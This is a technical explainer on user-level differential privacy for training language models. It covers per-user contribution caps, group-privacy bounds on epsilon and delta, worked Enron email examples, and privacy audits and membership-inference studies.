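# Contribution bounding for user-level differential privacy: capping examples per user and applying group privacy

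## What differential privacy protects: one example or one person

Contribution bounding limits how many examples any one person may have in a machine-learning model's training set, so that an algorithm designed to protect single examples can also protect people who supply many. The protection is differential privacy (DP), a mathematical guarantee that an algorithm's output changes little when one unit of data is added to or removed from its input. The unit can be one example or one person, and the strength of the guarantee depends on that choice. The same algorithm with the same settings can strongly protect a single email but give almost no protection to someone who wrote five thousand of the emails in the training set.

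### The guarantee

DP is a property of randomised algorithms, whose output varies from run to run even on the same data. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one unit. These are *neighbouring datasets*. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When M trains a model, its output is the model's weights. Epsilon limits how much more likely one unit of data can make any outcome. Delta is a small extra allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit. It has to be very small because an algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With n records and a δ of 1/n, that algorithm would expose one record on average. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of private synthetic data, therefore recommends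 a δ below one over the number of units in the dataset.

The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice's record was in the data, and then sees the output. If we ignore δ, the attacker's confidence can rise to at most 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the inequality alone rules out very little. Ponomareva and colleagues nonetheless call values under ten reasonable and values under one strong. People usually defend the larger values by arguing that the definition covers the worst case, an attacker who knows every other record and has large computing resources, and that real attackers are less successful. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim that the guarantee does not establish.

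### Sensitivity, with a noisy count

Suppose a company wants to publish how many emails in its archive mention a merger. Adding or removing one email changes this count by at most 1. The largest change between any two neighbouring datasets is the count's *sensitivity*, which determines how much noise the company must add. The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is σ times the sensitivity. For ε below 1, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is enough. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ ≈ 10.6, so the published count will typically be off by about ten, which hardly matters in a large archive.

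If the unit is a person, and one person wrote 5,049 emails, removing that person could lower the count by 5,049, so the noise needs a standard deviation of about 53,500. That much noise makes the count worthless for most purposes, although the formula and ε are the same and only the meaning of "neighbouring" has changed.

### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn from gradients. The gradient for an example gives the direction in which changing the weights alters the model's error on that example fastest. Gradients have no natural maximum size, so ordinary training has no useful bound on its sensitivity. DP-SGD, a private form of stochastic gradient descent that Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, imposes a bound. Each training step has four parts.

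1. **Sampling.** Each of the N training examples enters the batch independently with probability B/N. This is Poisson sampling. B is the average batch size, and the actual size varies from step to step.
2. **Clipping.** For each example in the batch, the algorithm computes the gradient g and replaces it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
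3. **Noise.** The algorithm adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. Here σ is the *noise multiplier*.
4. **Update.** It divides the noisy sum by B, multiplies by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, so the sensitivity is C. The third part is the Gaussian mechanism again. Each step leaks a little information, and the leaks add up over thousands of steps. Calculating the total is called privacy accounting.

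Sampling makes the total privacy loss much smaller. With 240,173 emails and batches of 1,024 on average, a given email has a 0.43% chance of entering any one batch. Its gradient is absent from most steps, and an observer does not know which ones. This strengthening of the privacy guarantee is called *amplification by sampling*.

Both devices work on single examples. Someone with 5,049 emails in that dataset would have 21 or 22 of them in an average batch, and almost every batch would include at least one. Clipping would limit each email's gradient to length C, but the sum of that person's gradients could be longer than 20C.

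### Two choices of neighbour

Example-level and user-level DP use the same inequality but differ in the *privacy unit*, which is the data that D contains and D′ lacks. The unit is one example in example-level DP and everything one user contributed in user-level DP.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines both example-level and user-level privacy by adding or removing a unit. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses replacement instead. It assumes n users with m examples each, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ in at most one user's examples, all m of which may change. Replacing a unit amounts to removing one and adding another, so a given ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under replacement. In DP-SGD, for example, removing an example changes the sum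 of gradients by at most the clipping norm C, but replacing it with one whose gradient points the opposite way can change the sum by up to 2C. An ε is therefore hard to interpret, and even harder to compare with another, if the unit and the definition of neighbours are not stated.

The gap between example-level and user-level protection can be larger when people contribute unevenly. Chua and colleagues used the Enron emails, a standard research dataset of real correspondence, and treated each sender as a user. Their training set has 240,173 emails. The median sender wrote 2, the mean is 13.2, and the most prolific sender wrote 5,049, about 2% of the total. If a model is trained on these emails with example-level ε = 1, every email gets the same guarantee, but a sender's guarantee depends on how many emails they wrote. Removing a sender means removing all of their emails, and the simplest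 general bound multiplies ε by that number. For the median sender, this gives ε = 2, which is still a meaningful limit. For the most prolific, it gives ε = 5,049, and a factor of e^5,049 is too large to be a meaningful limit.

This is an upper bound, and the actual leakage could be far lower. But the person with the most at stake in the archive has the weakest guarantee, and a single published ε does not show that.

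Even a "user" only approximates a person. Datasets record account names or email addresses, and, as Ponomareva and colleagues point out, some people have several accounts while others share one. Someone with two accounts under an account-level guarantee of ε = 1 has an effective ε of about 2. That error is tolerable, but thousands of unprotected duplicates would weaken the guarantee far more.

### Facts that recur

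Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of customers who talk to a banking assistant. One customer may have many conversations, most of which mention the same account number. Example-level DP compares a model trained on all the conversations with a model trained on all but one. Both models may learn the account number from the customer's other conversations, and the guarantee still holds because it limits what a model can learn from any one conversation, not from all of them together.

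Without DP, repeating a secret in the training data makes a model much more likely to reproduce it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, then prompted the models with the text that preceded them. In one run on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they used the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition. The model reproduced none of the secrets when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times, 90% at ten times and 98% at fifty.

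Noor and colleagues made 9,600 attempts to recover secrets from four models trained with DP-SGD at an example-level ε of 5. None succeeded, even for secrets with fifty copies, for which the general bound is ε = 250, too large to be a meaningful guarantee. DP-SGD therefore protected repeated secrets much better than the bound guarantees, at least for these attacks and these models of one to two billion parameters. Noor and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. Adding the noise also reduced one model's accuracy on a language-inference task from 81% with clipping alone to 47%.

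In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a fact must recur before a privately trained model learns it. They trained GPT-2, an older and smaller model, on invented facts that appeared up to 60 times in each pass through the data. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them. At ε = 30, it learned the facts that appeared 60 times per pass. A model can therefore learn a repeated fact despite example-level noise, though in this experiment it did so only when the privacy guarantee was already loose.

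### Inferring that someone took part

An attacker can do harm without extracting details such as a phone number. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on messages from patients with one disease, an attacker who learns that a person's messages were among them learns that the person has the disease. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla et al., 2023) describes an attack that tests whether a person's data was used for fine-tuning. The attacker needs a few texts by that person, which need not come from the training set, and the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to each. For each text, the attacker divides this probability by the one from a reference model, such as the same model before fine-tuning, and takes the logarithm. The attacker then averages the results over the texts. A high average suggests that the fine-tuned model has adapted to the person's way of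 writing.

AUROC measures the attack's success as the chance that it gives a randomly chosen participant a higher score than a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing yields 50%. Against a model with 125 million parameters, the attack reached 88% on Enron emails, 66% on news articles (with each website as a "user") and 56% on Reddit comments. The attacker had an advantage on Enron because this version of the dataset had only 136 senders, with a median of 279 emails each, and because emails carry names and signatures.

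Kandpal and colleagues then trained on the Enron emails with example-level DP. The attack's AUROC fell to 64.7% at ε = 2 and was only slightly higher, 67.9%, at ε = 32. Both are still well above the 50% expected from guessing, and the model also became worse at predicting email text. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-participants, the attack identified 8.8% of participants at ε = 2. A user-level guarantee with the same ε would cap that share at about 7.4%. With so few senders, the difference is one or two people, so it is weak evidence on its own. It is safer to rely on the formal definition, under which an example-level ε of 2 sets no such cap for a person with hundreds of emails.

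Newer attacks do not need texts written by the target. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, give a language model a few clues about a person and judge from its answers whether information about that person was in its training data. They reach an AUROC of up to 0.97 using only the generated text. They did not test DP, but the attack relies on scattered mentions, each of which may reveal only an employer or a relative. An example-level guarantee covers each mention separately.

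### A unit of 1,024 tokens

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in September 2025, with DP from the start of pretraining. In *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state its guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The developers packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several, so a sequence does not correspond to one document or one person. Their sampling could also include a document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. A blogger with 100,000 tokens in the data would fill about 98 sequences, for which the general bound is an ε of nearly 200.

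Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can in general supply one that many sequences contain. They call the sequence a natural unit for this mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles, and add that user-level DP would be better wherever data maps clearly to users. The choice seems reasonable for web text, most of which has no reliable record of who wrote it. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues detected no memorised training text in tests for verbatim recall.

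The guarantee also covers only pretraining. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP, it reproduced 46% of the secrets that appeared fifty times in the new data. The case for a user-level guarantee is strongest in fine-tuning, because emails, chats and support tickets are usually linked to an account.

The common training libraries, however, implement example-level DP. Noor and colleagues used Opacus, a PyTorch library, and VaultGemma's developers used components of JAX Privacy. Both teams clipped each example's gradient. A company that uses such tools to fine-tune on its customers' emails gets an ε for each email, but its customers need an ε for each person. To get that, the company can cap the number of emails per customer before training and keep the algorithm unchanged, or it can rewrite the algorithm to sample customers and clip each customer's averaged gradient.

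## Capping each user's examples by subsampling

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) describes the capping procedure for DP-SGD, but the procedure works with any algorithm that has an example-level guarantee.

1. Group the examples by user.
2. Keep at most k examples from each user, or all of them if the user has k or fewer. The number k is the *cap*.
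3. Pool the remaining examples into one dataset.
4. Run the example-level algorithm on the pool, and calculate its guarantee for a change of k examples instead of one.

With k = 10, the most prolific Enron sender contributes 10 emails instead of 5,049, and the median sender still contributes both of their emails. Removing any one sender now lowers the count of merger emails by at most 10. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 106, compared with 53,500 for the uncapped count. However, the capped count omits every email above the cap, so it is too low.

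Ponomareva and colleagues list other algorithms that can run on capped data. One is private inference, in which a language model writes synthetic text token by token with private examples in its prompt. Another is Private Evolution, which adds noise to votes from the private examples and uses them to choose which of a model's samples to develop further. The cap requires no new code in these algorithms or in DP-SGD libraries such as Opacus and JAX Privacy, only a change to the accounting.

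### Why the cap protects the whole user

Let D be a dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset with one more user, Alice. Let M be an algorithm with an example-level guarantee of (ε, δ) for adding or removing one example. The proof compares M's output on the capped version of D with its output on the capped version of D′.

1. **Fix everyone else's selection.** Suppose that the random choices for all users except Alice have come out in one particular way, and call the resulting pool P. The choice of Bob's examples depends only on Bob's data and on chance, so P is exactly as likely under D′ as under D.
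2. **Add Alice.** Under D, the input to M is P. Under D′, it is P together with a set A of Alice's examples, and A has at most k members.
3. **Apply group privacy.** We can get from P to P ∪ A by adding at most k examples one at a time. The example-level guarantee limits the change in M's output at every step, and chaining the steps gives, for every set S of outputs,

   Pr[M(P ∪ A) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε_k) · Pr[M(P) ∈ S] + δ_k.

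The same inequality holds with P and P ∪ A exchanged. Here ε_k is kε, and δ_k is at least kδ and sometimes far more.
4. **We average over the selections.** The inequality holds for every P and every A with the same ε_k and δ_k, so we can weight each case by its probability and add them up. The left side becomes the probability that capping D′ and running M gives an output in S, and Pr[M(P) ∈ S] on the right becomes the same probability for D. The result is user-level (ε_k, δ_k)-DP.

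Averaging cannot weaken the guarantee because both sides of the inequality are linear in the probabilities. Charles and colleagues prove more generally that if two output distributions are mixtures with the same weights, the gap between the mixtures is no larger than the largest gap between their matching parts. The proof needs Bob's selection to be independent of Alice's data so that the weights are equal.

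The bound is for a user who reaches the cap of k examples. Even if k is 10, someone with two emails adds only two examples to the pool and gets a guarantee of 2ε. Each single email keeps a guarantee at least as strong as its original ε. A company can therefore publish both example-level and user-level guarantees for the same training run.

Under the replacement definition of neighbours, another user, Carol, takes Alice's place, so we compare P ∪ A with P ∪ A′, where A′ contains Carol's examples. Up to k examples leave the pool and up to k enter it, so an add-or-remove guarantee for M has to cover 2k changes. If M's own guarantee is for replacing an example, and Alice and Carol both contribute exactly k, then k replacements are enough. *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2023) works in this setting and assumes that all users have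 equally many examples. In practice, users have different numbers of examples. If Alice has two emails and Carol has ten, replacements alone cannot turn one pool into the other unless the company fills the empty places with blank examples.

### Which examples the company may keep

The proof holds however A depends on Alice's own data. The company may keep her k most recent emails, or use one of the rules that Chua and colleagues tested, such as k at random, the k longest or the k shortest. The choice of rule affects how well the model learns but not the guarantee, because Alice's emails don't affect which of Bob's the company keeps.

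Comparing examples between users can let one user affect more examples than the cap. Suppose the company deletes every email that closely resembles someone else's, and Alice wrote one email that closely resembles 500 emails from other users, which do not closely resemble each other. If Alice's data is included, those 500 emails are deleted, so the pool P is no longer the same with and without her. Group privacy then has to cover more than 500 changes, even though Alice never exceeded the cap.

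This problem arises in practice because developers often deduplicate training data to reduce memorisation. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that if a developer deduplicates a dataset and then runs DP-SGD, one collected example can affect many examples in the filtered set, which the usual analysis of DP-SGD does not account for. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) reports that an attack designed to exploit this made the measured privacy loss more than five times worse. Filling in missing values with the dataset average causes a similar problem, since one person's data then affects every record that had a gap.

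In such cases, group privacy may have to cover a group as large as the dataset. Hu and colleagues obtain much better bounds by working out how much one record can change the result of the preprocessing, so a company can keep deduplication as long as it includes it in the privacy accounting. It is simpler to deduplicate each user's emails separately, which the proof allows, or to filter against a public dataset. Survey statisticians face the same difficulty. *Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes* (2020) analyzes stratified and cluster sampling and shows that a sampling design that depends on the data can make privacy worse.

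### Enforcing the cap

The cap has to hold for every user in every possible dataset. Discarding 99% of the Enron emails at random would leave most senders with one email or none, but the most prolific sender, with 5,049, would keep about 50 and could by chance keep them all. *Differentially Private SQL with Bounded User Contribution* (Wilson, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses reservoir sampling instead. The program reads a user's records once and keeps the first k. After that, the i-th record replaces a randomly chosen one of the k kept records with probability k/i. Each of the user's records has the same chance of being kept, and the user never has more than k. Taking the first k would be just as private, but might bias the data if the order of the records is meaningful.

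Later processing can undo the cap. Suppose the company keeps ten emails per customer and then splits them into sequences of 512 tokens. A customer who writes long emails could end up with forty sequences, and DP-SGD clips the gradient of each one separately. The company should split the emails first and then cap the number of sequences per customer, so that it counts the same units that the algorithm clips. An audit with planted secrets can test whether the whole pipeline respects the limit. Ponomareva and colleagues describe audits that repeat each secret at least k times, to imitate a user who mentions it in every example.

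**Accounts and people.** The cap applies to whatever the user identifier refers to. In the system of Wilson and colleagues, the column that identifies a row's owner can hold a device, an organisation or even a unique row number. If it holds a row number, the system protects rows rather than people. Someone with two accounts gets two caps and can have 2k examples in the pool. People who share an account share one cap, but the guarantee for each of them is not quite the same as the account's. If one of them had never written anything, the company might have filled the free places with the other's emails. This would replace the account's data rather than remove it, which can change up to 2k examples.

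The proof also assumes that each example has one owner. An email has a sender and recipients, and if all of them count as owners, the company can no longer select each user's examples separately. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) treats the selection as a joint optimisation problem.

Even when each text has a single author, one training example can contain text from several users. Developers often pack several short texts into one training sequence, as VaultGemma's did, because padding wastes computation. If a sequence contains emails from Alice, Bob and Carol, removing Alice's data changes the sequence instead of removing it. Like replacing an example, this can shift the sum of gradients by up to 2C, twice what the standard analysis of DP-SGD allows for.

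The problem is worse if the developer joins all the texts into one long stream and cuts it every 1,024 tokens. An extra email near the beginning then shifts every later cut and changes nearly every sequence after it. Capping the number of Alice's emails doesn't limit how many sequences change. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend turning packing off when using standard tools for DP fine-tuning, because otherwise the developer has to adjust the sensitivity and the accounting. A company that needs the efficiency of packing could pack each user's texts separately and then cap the number of sequences per user, so that each sequence still belongs to one user.

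### Why random selection gives no further discount

Since amplification by sampling makes DP-SGD's guarantee stronger, one might expect a bonus for choosing the k examples at random. A single email does get one. Ghazi and colleagues quote the standard result: if an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm runs on a random fraction η of the records, the guarantee for replacing one record improves to

ε′ = ln(1 + η(e^ε − 1)), δ′ = ηδ.

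We can apply this to one sender's emails while holding everyone else's fixed. Choosing 10 of the sender's 5,049 emails gives η ≈ 0.2%. Any one email is therefore usually left out of the pool, so an example-level ε of 1 falls to about 0.0034 for that email.

The sender is still in the pool, though. If all 5,049 of their emails are identical, the pool contains ten copies of the same text whether the company draws ten at random or picks the first ten. The draw creates no uncertainty about this person, and DP has to hold for every possible user. *The Adverse Effects of Omitting Records in Differential Privacy* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that some sampling strategies do not amplify privacy. Few people write the same email thousands of times, but many put the same signature or account number in every email, and the draw creates no uncertainty about that information either.

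Sampling lowers the user-level ε only if it might leave a user out altogether. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) gives the rule that sampling whole users multiplies a small ε by roughly the share of users in the sample. If a company drew 10% of its customers at random, an ε of 0.1 would become about 0.01. DP-SGD's random batches have a similar effect later, because a batch often contains none or only some of a user's k examples. That reduction comes from the random batches, not from how the company chose the k examples.

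### One example per user

When k = 1, the group in the proof has one member, so user-level and example-level DP are the same and the algorithm's ε and δ don't change. This holds for every algorithm, even if nobody has worked out its guarantee for larger groups. It also holds for replacement if every user supplies one example. Some experiments assume this kind of data from the start. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia with one document as the privacy unit, to represent settings in which every document comes from a different person.

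For Enron, k = 1 would leave about 18,000 of the 240,173 emails. Ponomareva and colleagues say that keeping more than one example per user is often better, because the larger and more varied dataset allows the same guarantee with less noise.

In principle, an algorithm can get more out of the additional examples than either choice does. Ghazi and colleagues mention discarding all but one example per user as the obvious way to turn an example-level algorithm into a user-level one, then construct a better method. For many learning tasks, when each user has m examples, their method reduces the number of users needed for privacy by a factor of roughly √m, so a hundred examples per user would cut it about tenfold. It must search for a subset of the data on which the algorithm's output is stable. Charles and colleagues point out that this search can take longer than any polynomial in the number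 of examples, which rules it out for language models, whereas capping takes one pass through the dataset.

### The same idea in database queries

Database researchers faced this problem before people fine-tuned language models with DP. Earlier private query systems such as PINQ and Flex used one record as the privacy unit, which protects a person only if that person has one record. Wilson and colleagues at Google built a system in which every row has an owner and the guarantee covers all of an owner's rows. Their example is an analyst who uses a log of website visits to count how many people use each browser.

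One person may have visited thousands of times, so adding noise to the number of visits per browser is not enough. The system therefore counts each person at most once per browser. Someone who uses many browsers could still affect many counts, so the system randomly keeps at most C_u of each person's browsers and drops the rest. One person can then change at most C_u counts by 1 each, and noise with scale C_u/ε on every count covers this. This is the same cap and group privacy argument as before, with C_u in place of k.

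The list of browsers can itself reveal someone's presence in the data if only one person uses a particular browser, so the system leaves out any browser whose noisy count falls below a threshold. The threshold rises with the cap. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a threshold of about 14 people for C_u = 1 and about 75 for C_u = 5. A higher cap keeps more of each person's data, but it also adds noise and hides more rare browsers.

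Wilson and colleagues also tested what happens when an analyst assumes a limit on rows per user that some users exceed. They ran a counting query from a standard benchmark at ε = 0.1. With a correct limit of 373 rows per user, the median error was 0.175% in their system and 0.179% in PINQ. They then deliberately set the limit to 1. Their system enforced it by discarding nearly all the rows, which raised its error to 99.3%. PINQ's error fell to 0.0005% because it still counted every row but added only enough noise to hide one. PINQ's answer was more accurate but failed to protect users, and an analyst who compared only accuracy would have missed this.

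The system also forbids intermediate rows that combine data from different people, for the same reason that packing causes trouble in training. A query that joins two tables must match rows with the same owner, and the system applies the cap after the join because a join can turn one row into many. These restrictions can change what a query means. Damien Desfontaines, one of the developers, explains in his doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, that an average over all rows becomes an average of each person's average. The two results could be completely different, though he saw no significant bias in practical applications.

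*DPSQL+* (2026), a library for private SQL queries, refines the selection by applying the cap twice, once before the threshold removes rare groups and once after, so people don't use up their allowance on groups that never appear in the results. The second selection depends on other people's data, but only through the list of surviving groups, which the library releases under DP anyway.

Google uses contribution bounds on data from Android phones. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an application to the Recorder app, in which a Gemma model labels transcripts of recordings inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server that even its operator cannot look into. Only a differentially private histogram of the labels leaves this environment. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) lists the bounds that Google's system needs for such queries, including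 a limit on the number of groups to which one privacy unit may contribute. Without such bounds, no finite amount of noise could hide a unit's contribution.

Analysts can set the bounds to any values without affecting the privacy guarantee, because the system enforces them. A bound that is too low biases the results, and one that is too high adds unnecessary noise. Since few analysts know good values in advance, the system can estimate missing bounds from a random sample large enough to be representative with 90% probability. In Google's systems for learning from phones, the privacy unit is, strictly speaking, the device, which serves as a proxy for the user.

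## Group privacy: how the cap changes epsilon and delta

If a company caps its data at k emails per sender, adding or removing one sender can change up to k emails, so the privacy guarantee has to cover all of them together. Epsilon becomes kε. Delta can grow far faster than k, and this growth is easy to underestimate at the larger values of ε common for language models.

### Adding the emails one at a time

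Suppose Alice has three emails in the capped pool. Let P₀ be the pool without her, and add her emails one by one to get P₁, P₂ and P₃. Neighbouring pools differ by one email, so the example-level guarantee (ε, δ) covers each pair. Choose any set S of outputs, and let p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the algorithm's output falls in S when it runs on each pool. Then

p₃ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ

≤ e^ε · (e^ε · p₁ + δ) + δ

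≤ e^(3ε) · p₀ + (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε)) · δ.

With k emails, the bracket becomes 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). This is a geometric sum, in which each term is e^ε times the one before, and it equals (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The guarantee for the whole group is therefore

ε_k = kε, δ_k = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

If δ is zero, which is called pure DP, only the factor k on ε remains.

Ghazi and colleagues state the formula in this exact form. Vadhan's *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) proves it by the same steps, then simplifies δ_k to k · e^(kε) · δ, which is larger because it replaces every term of the sum with e^(kε). For ten emails at ε = 0.8, the exact formula multiplies δ by 2,432 and the simplified one by 29,810. Vadhan's *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) reports that the tutorial omitted the factor k in several places where it applied the result.

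This is the black-box conversion. It needs one pair (ε, δ) and no other information about the algorithm.

### Why delta grows faster than k

Each step of the walk adds one δ and can multiply the δ from earlier steps by e^ε, so the δ from Alice's first email can grow with every email that follows, while the δ from her last email counts only once. Ten emails multiply δ by 16 at ε = 0.1, where this growth hardly matters, and by 12,818 at ε = 1.

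A more familiar rule, which Vadhan calls basic composition, applies when a company runs k algorithms on the same data and only one email changes. The total guarantee is then (kε, kδ). Group privacy applies to one algorithm and k changed emails, and it also gives kε but not kδ.

Some real algorithms also show this fast growth. Suppose a system uses the log of website visits from the database example, with each visit as the privacy unit. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to the number of visits from each browser and publishes a browser's name only if the noisy number exceeds 14.1. This satisfies example-level DP with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If Alice is the only person who uses a certain browser, its name never appears without her data. If she visits once, it appears with probability one in a million, and each further visit multiplies that probability by e until it gets close to one half. After ten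 visits the probability is 0.8%, and after twenty it is more than 99%. The formula gives 1.3% for ten visits, which overstates the risk by a factor of only 1.6.

Beyond a certain group size the formula guarantees nothing, because δ_k exceeds 1 and no probability can. Vadhan puts the limit at about ln(1/δ)/ε, which is 13.8 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The average Enron sender wrote 13.2 emails, just under that limit. For an uncapped sender with fifteen, the exact formula gives a δ of 1.9. The formula therefore guarantees nothing for the most prolific sender, who wrote 5,049 emails, which is worse than an ε of 5,049 alone suggests. Pure DP has no such cut-off. Even at ε = 5,049, it guarantees that any output possible with the group's data is also possible without it, but little else.

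### Starting from the guarantee for the user

In practice a company first decides what to promise each person, say (ε\*, δ\*), and then needs settings for the example-level algorithm. Solving the formula for these gives

ε = ε\*/k, δ = δ\* · (e^(ε\*/k) − 1)/(e^(ε\*) − 1).

Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi give essentially this form of the rule in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018). The table applies it to a target of δ\* = 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the user-level δ from the shortcut of dividing both ε\* and δ\* by k.

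| Target ε\* | Cap k | Required example-level ε | Required example-level δ | User-level δ if both are divided by k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | 100 | 0.08 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

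Lowering δ to these very small values adds much less noise than lowering ε. Gaussian noise grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the square root of ln(1/δ). For k = 10 and ε\* = 8, the simple formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives about 25% more noise when δ falls from 10⁻⁶ to 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and ten times as much noise when ε falls from 8 to 0.8.

Very small values of δ can, however, cause numerical problems in software. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, reports that TensorFlow Privacy, a Google library, sometimes returned an infinite ε for a group because the δ needed for the calculation was too small for the library's arithmetic to handle reliably.

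The table covers adding or removing a user. For an add-or-remove algorithm to cover replacement, a company has to count each replacement as two changes, as *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) does, and use 2k in the formula. With a cap of 10 and ε\* = 8, it would run the algorithm at ε = 0.4 and δ = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### The shortcut of dividing both by k

In their guide, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend running any example-level algorithm with ε/b and δ/b, where b is the cap, to account for groups of size b. They cite Vadhan for this, but his lemma does not imply it. Dividing both parameters by b would be correct for basic composition.

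The size of this error depends almost entirely on ε\*. For large caps, the shortcut makes δ too large by a factor of about (e^(ε\*) − 1)/ε\*. Few people would object to a factor of 1.05 at ε\* = 0.1 or 1.7 at ε\* = 1, but at ε\* = 8 the factor is 372. With a cap of 10, a company that aims for (8, 10⁻⁶) and uses the shortcut can claim only (8, 2.4 × 10⁻⁴).

For the roughly 18,000 Enron senders, that δ is about four times the recommended limit of one over the number of users.

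The value 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ is only an upper bound on δ, so a real algorithm may do better. For Gaussian noise, we can calculate the exact δ, and it also exceeds the target.

### Group rules for other definitions of DP

An algorithm that satisfies DP at one pair (ε, δ) also satisfies it with a smaller δ at a larger ε, and the full curve of such pairs contains more information than any one of them. Balle and colleagues note that for Laplace and Gaussian noise, calculating from the full curve improves on the black-box conversion for all parameters. Two other definitions of DP summarise the whole curve for Gaussian noise in a single number, and both have simple rules for group privacy.

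*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) measures privacy by how hard it is for an attacker who sees an algorithm's output to tell which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. The algorithm is μ-GDP if this is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The paper calls μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline, and says that μ = 6 gives almost no privacy guarantee.

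For a group of k, μ becomes kμ. With the Gaussian mechanism it is easy to see why: μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and k records can shift a count k times as far as one record. The paper proves the rule for every μ-GDP algorithm. An algorithm with μ = 0.1 for one email is thus borderline for a sender with ten and nearly worthless for one with sixty. To turn μ back into the usual parameters, the paper gives the exact formula

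δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

We can use this formula to test the shortcut on the count of merger emails, with a cap of 10 and a target of (8, 10⁻⁶). The exact calculation gives a noise standard deviation of 6.5. The shortcut gives 5.8, about 12% too little, which raises the true user-level δ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 26 times the target. So the shortcut fails for an ordinary Gaussian count, although by less than the black-box bound suggests. The correct black-box conversion gives 7.0, which is only 7% more noise than necessary, even though the conversion doesn't depend on how the algorithm works.

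Bun and Steinke (2016) define zero-concentrated DP (zCDP) in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. The definition uses the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and has an adjustable order α. A larger α gives more weight to outputs that are much more likely under one dataset than under the other. An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if the divergence between its output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets is at most ρα for every α above 1.

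Under zCDP, ρ becomes k²ρ for a group of k, and the Gaussian mechanism reaches this bound exactly. For Gaussian noise, ρ equals μ²/2, so multiplying ρ by k² describes the same loss as multiplying μ by k. Bun and Steinke also show that ρ-zCDP implies an ε of ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)) for any δ. When ρ is small, the square root term dominates and ε grows roughly in proportion to k.

With either definition, a company should scale μ or ρ for the group first and then convert to (ε, δ), because it can then choose the final δ freely and never has to multiply a δ by a geometric sum. The simple zCDP conversion is a little loose. For the count with noise of 6.5, it gives ε = 9.2 at δ = 10⁻⁶, while the exact formula gives 8.

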